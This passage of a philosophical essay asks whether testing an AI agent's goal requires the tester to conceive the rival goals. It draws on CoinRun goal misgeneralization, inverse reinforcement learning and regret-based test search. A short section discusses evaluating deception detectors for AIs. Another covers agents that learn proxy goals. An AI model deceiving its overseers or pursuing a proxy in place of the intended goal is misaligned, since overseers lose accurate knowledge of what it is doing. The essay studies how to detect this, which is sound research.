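Hempel's best-known example is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. Hempel recounts in *Scientific Inquiry* that 260 of the 3,157 mothers in the hospital's First Maternity Division (8.2%) died of childbed fever in 1844. The death rate in the neighbouring division was much lower. One suggested explanation was that a priest frightened the women by walking through the First Division's wards to reach dying patients while an attendant rang a bell. Semmelweis persuaded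 the priest to take another route without the bell, but the deaths continued.

Rerouting the priest, like building the permeable wall, makes sense as a test only to someone who has already thought of the hypothesis. But the explanation that worked came from an accident. A student's scalpel cut the finger of one of Semmelweis's colleagues during an autopsy, and the colleague died of an illness that looked like childbed fever. This led Semmelweis to suspect that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands. He made them wash in a chlorine solution, and the death rate fell sharply. Semmelweis needed concepts to see why the accident mattered and to design the test that followed, but nobody had chosen the accident as a test, and it gave him his most useful observation before he had the hypothesis.

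Popper's argument directly supports the sorting thesis, that picking a few tests requires some division of situations into kinds, but getting from there to the tester's-concept thesis takes a further step. He describes puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette, ran away, and a few days later bolted at the sight of a rolled piece of white paper. They had evidently treated the paper as similar to the cigarette. Popper takes this to show that nothing can count as a repetition without a point of view, meaning a set of expectations or interests. A puppy's point of view sorts its surroundings, but it needn't involve a concept that the puppy can use in other thoughts.

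A dispute about purpose in machines raised the same problem in a form closer to CoinRun. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation in time or space to something else. By this definition, the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful but a clock's isn't, because the clock's movement doesn't lead to any particular final state. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but thought the distinction too useful to give up.

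The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that it is hard to say which outcome of a machine's behaviour is its goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run, for example, ends with the torpedo close to a ship, but also with a loud noise and a hole in the water. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper.

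Taylor's worry came up later in experiments on people. In a tracking task, a person uses a control to keep a moving cursor on a mark, and the experimenter records any distance between the two as error. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, pointed out that the person could just as well keep the cursor a fixed distance to one side. Experimenters prevent this by showing people where to hold the cursor, then analyse the results as if zero distance were a fact about the task. Powers thought this replaced the subject's purpose with the experimenter's. He proposed treating people and animals as control systems, which act to keep what they sense at a preferred value and oppose anything that disturbs it. This suggests a general test for goals, in which the tester disturbs a quantity and checks whether the system restores it, though the tester still has to decide which quantity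 to disturb.

Israel Scheffler's objection to theories like that of Rosenblueth and colleagues comes closest to premise 1. He published it in 1959 and repeated it in a 1963 book. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, is it trying to catch a mouse or a bird? Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that the obvious reply is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. It would presumably chase the mouse. But it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and nobody thinks it was crouching there for the cream.

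Offering the cat a mouse is therefore a poor test, even though the mouse hypothesis correctly predicts what will happen. Plugging the hole would be a better test, because a cat waiting for a mouse should eventually lose interest, whereas a cat hoping for cream has no reason to care about the hole. People find this test by comparing what the two hypotheses predict, and would not find it by checking the predictions of only one.

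### Putting a number on a test

Statisticians have a measure of how much a test should teach, which makes the role of the rival hypotheses explicit. The tester lists the possible goals and gives each a probability p(g). The tester's uncertainty about the goal G is then its entropy, measured in bits:

H(G) = −Σ_g p(g) log₂ p(g)

Two equally likely goals give 1 bit of uncertainty, three give about 1.585 bits, and a known goal gives none. Each possible outcome y of a test t would change the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The expected information gain of the test is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

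EIG(t) = H(G) − Σ_y p(y | t) · H(G | y, t)

If each goal predicts exactly one outcome, this simplifies to the entropy of the outcomes, so a test is worth 0 bits when all the listed goals predict the same outcome.

We can construct two tests for a CoinRun agent. In test A, the coin is on a ledge halfway along the level and the end wall is solid. In test B, the agent can pass through the end wall, and the coin is on the ground beyond it. We assume for now that the agent can do whatever its goal requires, and that an agent seeking the wall stays there once it arrives.

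In test A, "coin" predicts that the agent will collect the coin, while "right" and "wall" both predict that it will end up against the wall. In test B, "coin" and "right" both predict that it will pass through the wall, while "wall" predicts that it will stop. If the goals on the tester's list are equally likely, the tests are worth the following:

| Goals on the list | Test A | Test B | Both tests |
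|---|---|---|---|
| coin, right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| wall, right | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| coin, wall | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| coin, wall, right | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits | 1.585 bits |

With all three goals on the list, test A has a one-in-three chance of identifying the agent's goal, because only "coin" predicts that the agent will take the coin. Otherwise, "right" and "wall" remain equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, test A reduces the uncertainty from 1.585 bits to 0.667, a gain of 0.918 bits. Test B has the same expected gain, but the goal it can identify on its own is "wall". Running both tests identifies which of the three goals the agent has, because each predicts a different pair of results.

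Langosco and colleagues were roughly in the second row when they built the permeable wall. Their earlier tests with relocated coins had already made "coin" unlikely, so they would have learned little from relocating the coin again, while the wall could give them almost a full bit of information. A tester who had never thought of the wall would have been in the first row, where test B looks useless.

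That tester could also end up confidently wrong. Suppose the agent is seeking the wall, but the list contains only "coin" and "right". In test A the agent runs past the coin to the wall, and by Bayes' rule the probability of "right" rises to 100%. If the tester gives "wall" a 1% probability and divides the rest equally between the other two, test B is expected to yield about 0.08 bits instead of 0. Test A still comes first, at almost 1 bit, but after the agent passes the coin, "wall" is still on the list and test B can still provide information.

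The formula fits premise 4 fairly well, because a tester can't use it to rank tests without a list of goals and their predictions. It gives less support to premise 5, because the goals don't need names and the calculation is the same whether a person thought of them or a program generated them. A program could also choose the highest-scoring test at each step.

### Whether the agent could have gone for the coin

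An agent that runs past a coin may want it but fail to recognise it, as Langosco and colleagues mention. In training the coin was always beside the end wall, so the agent might have learned to recognise a coin only in that setting. It would then run past a coin on a ledge even though its goal was to get coins.

Lack of skill is a smaller worry here, since the agent jumps over gaps and dodges monsters on its way past the coin. It is harder to check whether the agent recognises the relocated coin. Comparing visible coins with invisible ones, as Langosco and colleagues did, doesn't help much, because an agent would behave as if the coin weren't there whether it didn't recognise the coin or didn't care about it.

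In the experiment with the 950 images, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, even at the end of a level, where the coin had been throughout training. If the network's goal was the coin but it recognised the coin only in its usual place, the coin should have made a difference there. The result makes this explanation less likely, but the evidence comes from the critic, and the permeable wall showed that the actor can behave differently.

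The doubt also makes the test less informative. Suppose only "coin" and "right" are on the list, with equal probability, and the tester is 80% confident that an agent that wanted coins would recognise one on a ledge. Test A then gives 0.61 bits of information on average instead of 1. If the agent runs past the coin, the probability that it wants the coin falls from one half to one sixth rather than to zero. A thousand more levels of the same kind wouldn't lower it further, because an agent that had never learned to recognise coins on ledges would miss all of them.

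Tugby discusses a similar case, Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that always misses slightly, and so wounds its prey but doesn't kill it. Anyone who judged the bird's goal by what it reliably achieves would conclude that it wanted to wound its prey. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe another case, in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. It is easy to tell that the patient's goal is to drink because the patient can say so.

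The same problem arises in tests for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence that it has only learned a routine. But a dog that was trying to mislead its owner would also keep whining if it couldn't tell that the owner was sceptical, so the test requires a separate check that the dog can tell.

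A change in the surroundings can also change the goal that the tester wants to measure. Tugby imagines the cat's owner arriving with salmon just as the mouse comes out of its hole. The cat loses interest in the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one until then.

Researchers can try to check an agent's abilities separately from its goal. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with some randomly placed coins learned to fetch them, so a network of that design can recognise a coin away from the wall, but this doesn't show that the original agent could. The definition that Shah and colleagues use suggests a more direct check, giving the original agent a little extra training to see whether it starts to fetch relocated coins. If it does, the training may have taught it to recognise the coin or given it the goal of fetching it, and its behaviour would look the same either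 way.

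## Choosing tests from a bare list of states

Inverse reinforcement learning offers the best formal challenge to the argument that choosing a test requires concepts of the rival goals. It infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, and some of its methods also choose the environments in which to watch the agent. These methods need only a numbered list of states, the distinct situations the environment can be in. They treat every way of assigning rewards to those states as a candidate goal, so researchers don't have to think of "get the coin" or "go right" beforehand.

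### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose that R lists the reward for arriving at each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π is the same table when the policy π picks the actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

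(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the reward there plus the discounted rewards that the policy collects afterward. Multiplying by P_π − P_a compares where the policy's action leads with where action a leads. In words, the agent cannot do better in any state by taking some other action once and then returning to its policy.

Many rewards usually meet this condition. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of three squares always moves right, then stays at the right-hand end. With γ = 0.9, the condition reduces to r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the squares from left to right. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) all qualify. Under the last of these, the left-hand square gives almost as much reward as the right-hand one, but the agent always leaves it because a long stay at the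 right-hand end is worth slightly more.

The rewards that fit a policy π in an environment E, within some upper and lower limits, form a set K(E, π). Each further environment adds another set, and only the rewards that belong to every set remain candidates. Most early methods observed a single environment and picked one reward from its set by a rule of thumb. Ng and Russell, for example, suggested the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But the agent would have behaved the same way with any other reward in the set.

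### Thirteen experiments for eight states

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the tester choose a series of environments instead. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward, one of which is representational. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences in different units. They lead to the same choices in every environment, so the tester can safely treat them as one goal. Amin and Singh also class constant rewards as a representational problem. A constant reward makes an agent indifferent between all states. Such an agent might do anything, including whatever the tester observed, so no series of experiments can rule out indifference.

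The other reason is experimental. Two rewards would lead to different choices in some environments, but not in those tried so far. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y and pass through y when y is on a shortest path to x. A maze with different walls can show that y matters. Another can show how much y matters, if the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

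To show that experiments can remove this second kind of uncertainty, Amin and Singh first imagine a tester who can set the transitions between states in any way at all. An action could take the agent from the start of a level straight to the end. The procedure then has two stages, both of them binary searches:

1. The tester pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it likes at least as much. A single experiment covers all the pairs, because the tester sees what the policy does in every state. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one remains. A similar tournament finds the worst state.
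2. The tester makes the best and worst states permanent, so that an agent that enters one stays there. From any other state s, the agent can either stay for good or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it accepts, R(s) is at most αR_min + (1 − α)R_max. If it stays, R(s) is at least that much. The tester adjusts α for each state separately, halving the possible range every time.

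With eight states, finding the best takes three experiments, which cut the candidates from eight to four, then two, then one. Finding the worst takes three more. Suppose the tester wants the other rewards to within 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Seven more experiments halve each range seven times, to 1/128, or about 0.008, for a total of 13. For d states and an accuracy of ε, the number of experiments is O(log(d/ε)), so it grows no faster than the logarithm of d/ε. At the same accuracy, 1,024 states would need 27 experiments, and about a million would need 47.

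Other work reduces the number of tests further by assuming more about the agent. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person whose reward for a task is the sum of their own unknown preferences and a known bonus that the tester can set. In every state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. Varying the bonus for staying reveals the values of all the states at once, and the number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states. This suits people, who can hear about a bonus and act on it, but a trained network generally can't take account of a bonus announced after training.

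The goals of agents that choose partly at random are easier to infer than those of perfect agents, because how often they take an action shows how much they prefer it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study such agents when rewards depend on both the state and the action. With 8 states and 4 actions, there are 32 unknown rewards, and the agent's action probabilities supply 24 independent numbers, so 8 degrees of freedom remain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a single environment still leaves the rewards undetermined in this way. But Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine every reward, up to a constant added to all of them.

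Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple check for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". The check stacks their transition tables into a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The environments are sufficiently different exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states.

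The rank check is a problem for premise 4, the claim that choosing a discriminating change for a reason requires representing the rival goals. The check gives a good reason to choose a second environment, and a program can run it before anyone has watched the agent or proposed a goal. A defender of the premise can point out, at most, that the calculation covers all possible goals at once, which is very different from having a specific goal such as "reach the end wall" in mind.

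### When the tester can only build walls

Real testers can't set transitions as they like, so Amin and Singh also consider a tester who has a fixed set of environments and a limited number of experiments. At each step, their greedy algorithm picks the environment whose least helpful result would shrink the set of remaining rewards the most. Expected information gain instead averages over the possible results.

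The greedy choice has a performance guarantee because an experiment never removes more rewards late in a series than it would have removed earlier. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n experiments, the greedy algorithm gets within ε of that reduction with at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper limit on the volume of the set at the start. The exact calculation is impractical, so Amin and Singh approximated it with random samples of environments and rewards.

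They tested the method on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid, where the tester could build walls but change nothing else. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the other 94 were worth nothing. The tester had to estimate all 100 values, and the error was the largest mistake on any square. With only one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried.

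After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm's average error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy algorithm had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The difference matters because a tester who found the large reward but missed one of the small ones would have an error of about 1. Still, random mazes removed most of the error that remained after a single maze. In each round, the greedy algorithm chose from only ten randomly generated mazes.

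Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a different rule in a maze with three goal squares and some lava. Given the remaining uncertainty about the reward, their algorithm looks for the maze in which even the best compromise policy would fall furthest short of policies made for each possible reward. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals. Repeating one maze failed because the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three, and some had no solution.

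The advantage was less consistent in simulated control tasks, where Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a new policy on the inferred reward and measured its performance. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the policy for a swimming robot scored 80 with chosen environments and 45 with random ones. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the score was 40 either way.

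### What the list leaves out

These methods can find the test that moves the coin without using the word "coin". Suppose someone divides CoinRun into four states, in which the character is (1) at the right-hand end with the coin, (2) at the right-hand end without it, (3) elsewhere with the coin, or (4) elsewhere without it. Amin and Singh's procedure would place these states on a scale, to within 0.01, in 11 experiments. "Get the coin" gives high values to states 1 and 3, and "go right" gives them to states 1 and 2. The most direct way to separate the goals is to offer a choice between states 2 and 3, which a program could find by pairing numbers and which is essentially the test Langosco and colleagues ran.

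Now suppose the list has only two states, "at the right-hand end" and "elsewhere". "Get the coin" is no longer a candidate goal, because no assignment of rewards to these two states expresses it. Amin and Singh count two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment built from the listed states. No experiment can separate situations that the list treats as one state, however freely the tester sets the transitions. An agent that wanted the coin would sometimes prefer the right-hand end and sometimes prefer to be elsewhere, depending on where the coin was. Only rewards that are equal for both states would be consistent with all its choices, so the agent would seem to have no goal.

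So the tester's-concept thesis fails for a tester who starts with a suitable list, because choosing the experiments then takes only arithmetic. The sorting thesis still holds, since the list itself divides situations into kinds. Whoever wrote the four-state list had already decided that the presence of the coin was worth recording, and the choice of tests depended mostly on that decision.

In the maze with three goals, the algorithm could add, remove or move obstacles, but it couldn't move the goal squares, which were green. In every maze it could build, a demonstrator looking for green squares would have taken the same paths as one heading for those three places. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, and choosing better among those mazes couldn't have removed it.

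Rolland and colleagues prove a related limit. If part of the state changes in a way that depends only on its own past, no number of environments of this kind will identify the reward. The backdrop of a CoinRun level is an example. An agent might value blue backdrops highly, but this would never affect its behaviour if it couldn't change the backdrop. A tester could let the character change the backdrop by jumping, but only if the available environments included one where this was possible.

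A tester can avoid choosing what to record by treating every possible image as a separate state. A 64-by-64 image with three colour channels of 8 bits each takes 64 × 64 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 bits, so there are 2^98,304 possible images, a number with 29,593 digits. The number of experiments stays manageable because it grows with the logarithm of the number of images. Finding the best image would take 98,304 rounds, finding the worst would take as many again, and placing the rest to within 0.01 would take 7. At one experiment a minute, the tester would finish in less than five months.

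Each of these experiments would have to specify transitions for all 2^98,304 images, which is more than any computer could store, and the tester would have to see how the agent responded to each image. Nearly all the images would look like static and could never occur in the game. Even if someone completed the procedure, the result would be a list of values for individual images. Someone or something would still have to group the images that contained a coin before anyone could conclude that the agent liked coins.

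Methods for large problems usually replace the list of states with a short list of features, such as the distance to the nearest wall, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Rolland and colleagues show that using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify. But the tester has to choose the features, and that choice rules out any goal that can't be written as a weighted sum of them.

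### Agents that don't adapt to the test

Amin and Singh also assume that the agent acts optimally in every new environment, as if it knew immediately how the transitions had changed. A trained network with fixed weights may not. Suppose the tester reverses the controls in the three-square corridor, so that "right" now moves the agent left. An agent that wanted to be at the right-hand end and knew about the change would press "left". A fixed network might keep pressing "right" and end up at the left-hand end.

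A tester who applied Ng and Russell's condition to that result would conclude that the agent preferred the left. The only rewards that fit both that result and the agent's original behaviour are those that give all three squares the same value. The agent would therefore appear indifferent, even if it had run to the right-hand end millions of times in training.

Retraining the network in each new environment would let it adapt, but could also give it a new goal, as extra training with relocated coins might. Rats, people and some AI systems can explore a changed maze without retraining, so the assumption is more reasonable for them. They still need time to learn what their actions now do.

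Small errors in this assumption can matter too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine the three usual models of how behaviour depends on reward, which are perfect optimality and two versions that allow for randomness. If the transitions the tester assumes differ even slightly from those the agent's behaviour is suited to, none of the models guarantees that the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies. Their companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. These results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. One of the main proofs depends on rewards that are close to zero everywhere, and Skalse and Abate accept that real agents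 may be unlikely to have them.

### When the agent's beliefs are uncertain

The reversed corridor shows that an agent's behaviour depends on both its goal and what it believes its actions will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) isolate the role of these beliefs. They assume that the tester knows the agent's goal and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They then ask what the agent's behaviour in training reveals about its choices in a new environment.

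Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Two types have blood pressure at level 1 and the other three at level 0. The AI will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two models of the world that the AI might have learned.

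| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | What works with the second drug, first model | What works with the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

Both models fit everything that happens in training, where A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. They also agree about types 1 and 4, because the second drug doesn't change these patients' blood pressure, but they disagree about the other types. In the first model, B works for 80% of patients who take the second drug and A for 20%, so the AI would choose B. In the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it would choose A. A tester who knows the goal but has seen only the training behaviour can't tell whether the AI will choose A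 or B for patients who take the second drug.

Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when a tester can rule a decision out. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the tester can be sure that it won't choose a decision d* when there is an alternative d for which

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) > 1

Here z is the condition that the new environment imposes (blood pressure at level 1), and Y is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the probability in training that a patient given d has condition z and an outcome of Y = 1. The second is the probability that a patient given d* has condition z and an outcome of Y = 0. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out A and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out B, so the tester can rule out neither.

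When the treatment doesn't affect whether patients have condition z, neither term can be larger than the frequency of z. The tester therefore can't rule out anything unless z was present in more than half of the training cases. The original CoinRun training had no coins on ledges, so by this standard the agent's behaviour in training can't be used to predict what it will do when it encounters one. The standard is severe because it treats bizarre and natural models of the world alike. Testers who assume that agents learn simple models could predict more, but their predictions would depend on that assumption as well as the behaviour.

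Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities, provided it has learned the effects of its decisions in each. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of training behaviour rules out any decision.

In the case closest to CoinRun, the AI has learned a proxy for the intended goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if the tester knows nothing about how the two are related, the tester again cannot rule anything out from the AI's behaviour. They then suppose that whenever a treatment achieves the intended result, it also satisfies the proxy with probability at least α. The AI's preference for d over an alternative, measured from −1 to 1, is then at least αP_d(z, Y = 1) − 1. To rule out the alternative, the tester needs this lower limit to be above zero. The limit is never above zero, even when α is 1 and the proxy is satisfied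 every time the intended goal is. CoinRun training was like this, because the agent reached the end wall whenever it got the coin.

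## Tests chosen by chance, by grid, or by disagreement between learned models

If a program had shuffled the objects in CoinRun levels at random, it would eventually have moved the coin, and the agent would still have run past it. A test can separate two goals even if nobody chose it for that purpose. So testers who don't want to guess the goal first could make random changes, or try every combination of changes from a list. They could also train several models that agree on the training data, then test the agent where the models disagree.

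### How often chance finds the right change

Suppose a program can change 30 features of a CoinRun level, and only the coin's position separates the goals. If it changes one feature at random in each test, it moves the coin once in 30 tests on average. It needs 68 tests for a 90% chance of moving the coin at least once, which a simulator can run quickly.

Some goals lead to different behavior only when two features change together. To distinguish "go right" from "reach the end wall", a tester has to make the wall permeable and also take the coin away from it, because touching the coin ends the episode. Thirty features make 435 pairs, so a program that changes two features at random in each test needs about 1,000 tests for the same 90% chance of trying the right pair. If three particular features had to change together, it would need more than 9,000.

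The program could instead change about half of the features in every test. The coin would then move in about half of the tests, along with 14 or 15 other changes, and someone would have to work out which change mattered. If a single feature is responsible and the agent always responds to it in the same way, each test rules out about half of the remaining features, so ten tests will usually leave just one. But an agent facing so many changes at once may stop doing anything sensible.

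Either way, somebody has to write the list of 30 features. A program that altered pixels at random wouldn't need a list, but it would mostly add static to the picture and almost never move a coin from one place to another. Picking tests by chance therefore still requires dividing situations into kinds, as the sorting thesis claims, although nobody has to think about what the agent might be pursuing.

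Someone or something also has to notice a chance result and see why it matters, as with the accident that helped Semmelweis. A log of how far right the agent gets would not show that it had passed the coin. A log of the reward would show a fall from 10 to 0, but the reward formula refers to the coin. A video would record everything, but a person would have to watch the runs and notice what had happened.

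### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

Random sampling works badly when revealing levels are rare. If one level in 10,000 separates the goals, a random batch of 256 levels has only a 2.5% chance of containing one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested programs that search for such levels without any information about what the wrong goal might be. These programs look for regret, the gap between the best return that any policy could get on a level and the return that the agent gets:

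G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the expected return, π is the agent's policy and π′ ranges over all possible policies. An agent that always runs to the corner of a maze has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Searching for low returns would be simpler, but it would also find mazes in which the cheese is walled in, where regret is zero because no policy can reach it.

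One of the programs samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores the ones with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. A more advanced program also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both programs are meant to train a better agent, but a level with high regret is also a discriminating test, provided the agent isn't failing simply because it lacks the skill to complete the level.

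In the maze with the cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The best of these methods edited levels and was given the exact highest possible return. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to one in 100,000. With no revealing levels at the start, the search could succeed only if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

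The best possible return is rarely known exactly outside small mazes, where a program can calculate the shortest route. The more realistic version estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. This estimate fails in the cases that matter most, because a maze where the agent has never reached the cheese appears unsolvable and gets an estimated regret of zero. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, the editing program did worse with this estimate than ordinary training on random levels did.

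The maze-choosing algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues also searches by regret, but without knowing the true reward. They prefer regret to choosing the environment that would most reduce the tester's uncertainty, because much of that uncertainty may concern squares that no good policy would visit. This makes sense if the tester wants an agent that performs well, but a tester who wants to know the agent's goal may care about those squares too, in case a later environment makes them worth visiting.

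The search by Abdel Sadek and colleagues needs no hypothesis about the wrong goal, but it needs a formula for the right one that is reliable even in levels that training seldom covers. It therefore fits the weaker form of premise 4, which requires the tester to represent only one of the goals. It also can't distinguish between wrong goals. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin on a ledge already has the highest possible regret there, whether it is pursuing the right-hand side or the end wall, so a search for high regret would gain nothing by going on to build the permeable wall.

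### Every pair of 24 objects

A grid tries every combination of the features on a list, so the choice of tests doesn't depend on chance. The study by Brown and Young is the most thorough example. Their agents moved around mazes of 8 by 8 squares, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Each goal object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which made 12 kinds. Twelve agents trained on one kind each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which gave another 96 agents. Brown and Young later added 190 more, whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing.

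The tests added a colour, green, and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds. Four colours and six shapes make 24 kinds of object and 276 pairs. Each agent met each pair in 100 mazes, so the 298 agents played more than 8 million episodes between them. The only result that counted was which object the agent reached first, or whether it had reached neither after 200 steps.

The scores s that Brown and Young fitted for each agent rest on the assumption that it would choose object A over object B with probability

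P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted 89.73% of the rest, averaged over the agents with and without distractors. That figure leaves out near-ties, in which the agent's preference for one object over the other was below 10 percentage points. Each training sequence produced only one agent, and all the agents had the same network design.

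Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, as earlier work on this type of network would suggest. But an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature in training, and black had the weakest influence of any colour, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

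Agents also went on valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, and a feature shared by both goals tended to stop them from learning to value the new feature. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and it did much worse when it could use only the last stage of training. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference to the model's accuracy, although in some cases reversing them changed an agent's preferences significantly.

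They also found what they call feature confusion, where training on one feature raises or lowers the value an agent puts on another. Their model measures this with a number for each pair of features. For diamonds and circles the number is 1.28, so training on diamonds made agents more likely to go for circles, which no agent had seen in training. For diamonds and hollow diamonds it is very close to zero. For rings, the number is instead higher with hollow diamonds (0.73) than with circles (0.25).

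These numbers suggest that the agents distinguished filled shapes from outlined ones. The model's ten features are the names of four colours and six shapes, so "filled" is not among them. The grid happened to vary it anyway, because some shapes were solid and others hollow. An exhaustive set of tests can therefore contain evidence about an unlisted feature, but that evidence appears as an odd relationship between the listed features, and someone has to think of the missing feature to explain it.

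The scores would barely reveal other goals. Suppose an agent always went to the nearer object, whatever it looked like. Because the objects' positions were random, the agent would reach each member of a pair about half of the time. Its scores would be nearly equal and it would appear indifferent, even though it always followed a single rule. Most of its pairs would also count as near-ties and be left out of the accuracy figure. Such a goal is plausible, since nearness to the cheese helped to predict the choices of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied.

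Brown and Young could have recorded distances, or added sizes to the grid. Five sizes would turn the 24 objects into 120 and the 276 pairs into 7,140. A computer could manage that, but each further feature multiplies the number of objects again. Anyone using a grid therefore has to guess which features are worth combining, instead of guessing the goal. That guess is much less specific, and it allowed Brown and Young to find preferences without having to predict them, but it still means sorting the situations before the first test.

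### Letting models find the rival hypotheses

The most serious challenge to the argument comes from methods that learn the rival hypotheses themselves. Lee, Yao and Finn introduced one of the first in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. A model that learned to tell the animals apart and one that learned to tell grass from sand would both label all of these photographs correctly. The models' labels for a picture of a cow in the desert would show which model was which.

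To find both models, Lee and colleagues train a single network with several output branches, called heads. Every head must label the training photographs correctly. Training also pushes the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Rewarding disagreement instead could produce one head that detects grass and another that always gives the opposite answer, though both would rely on the same feature.

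The program then ranks the new photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks a person to label the highest-ranked ones, and keeps the head that does best. Choosing photographs at random would waste labels on cases where the heads agree. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, one label was sometimes enough to pick the better of two heads.

This is very close to choosing a discriminating test. The program compares what two hypotheses predict and picks the case where the predictions differ most. No person has to think of "animal" or "background". But the unlabelled photographs limit what the program can find. Lee and colleagues describe them as specifying "the directions of functional variation that are most important to us".

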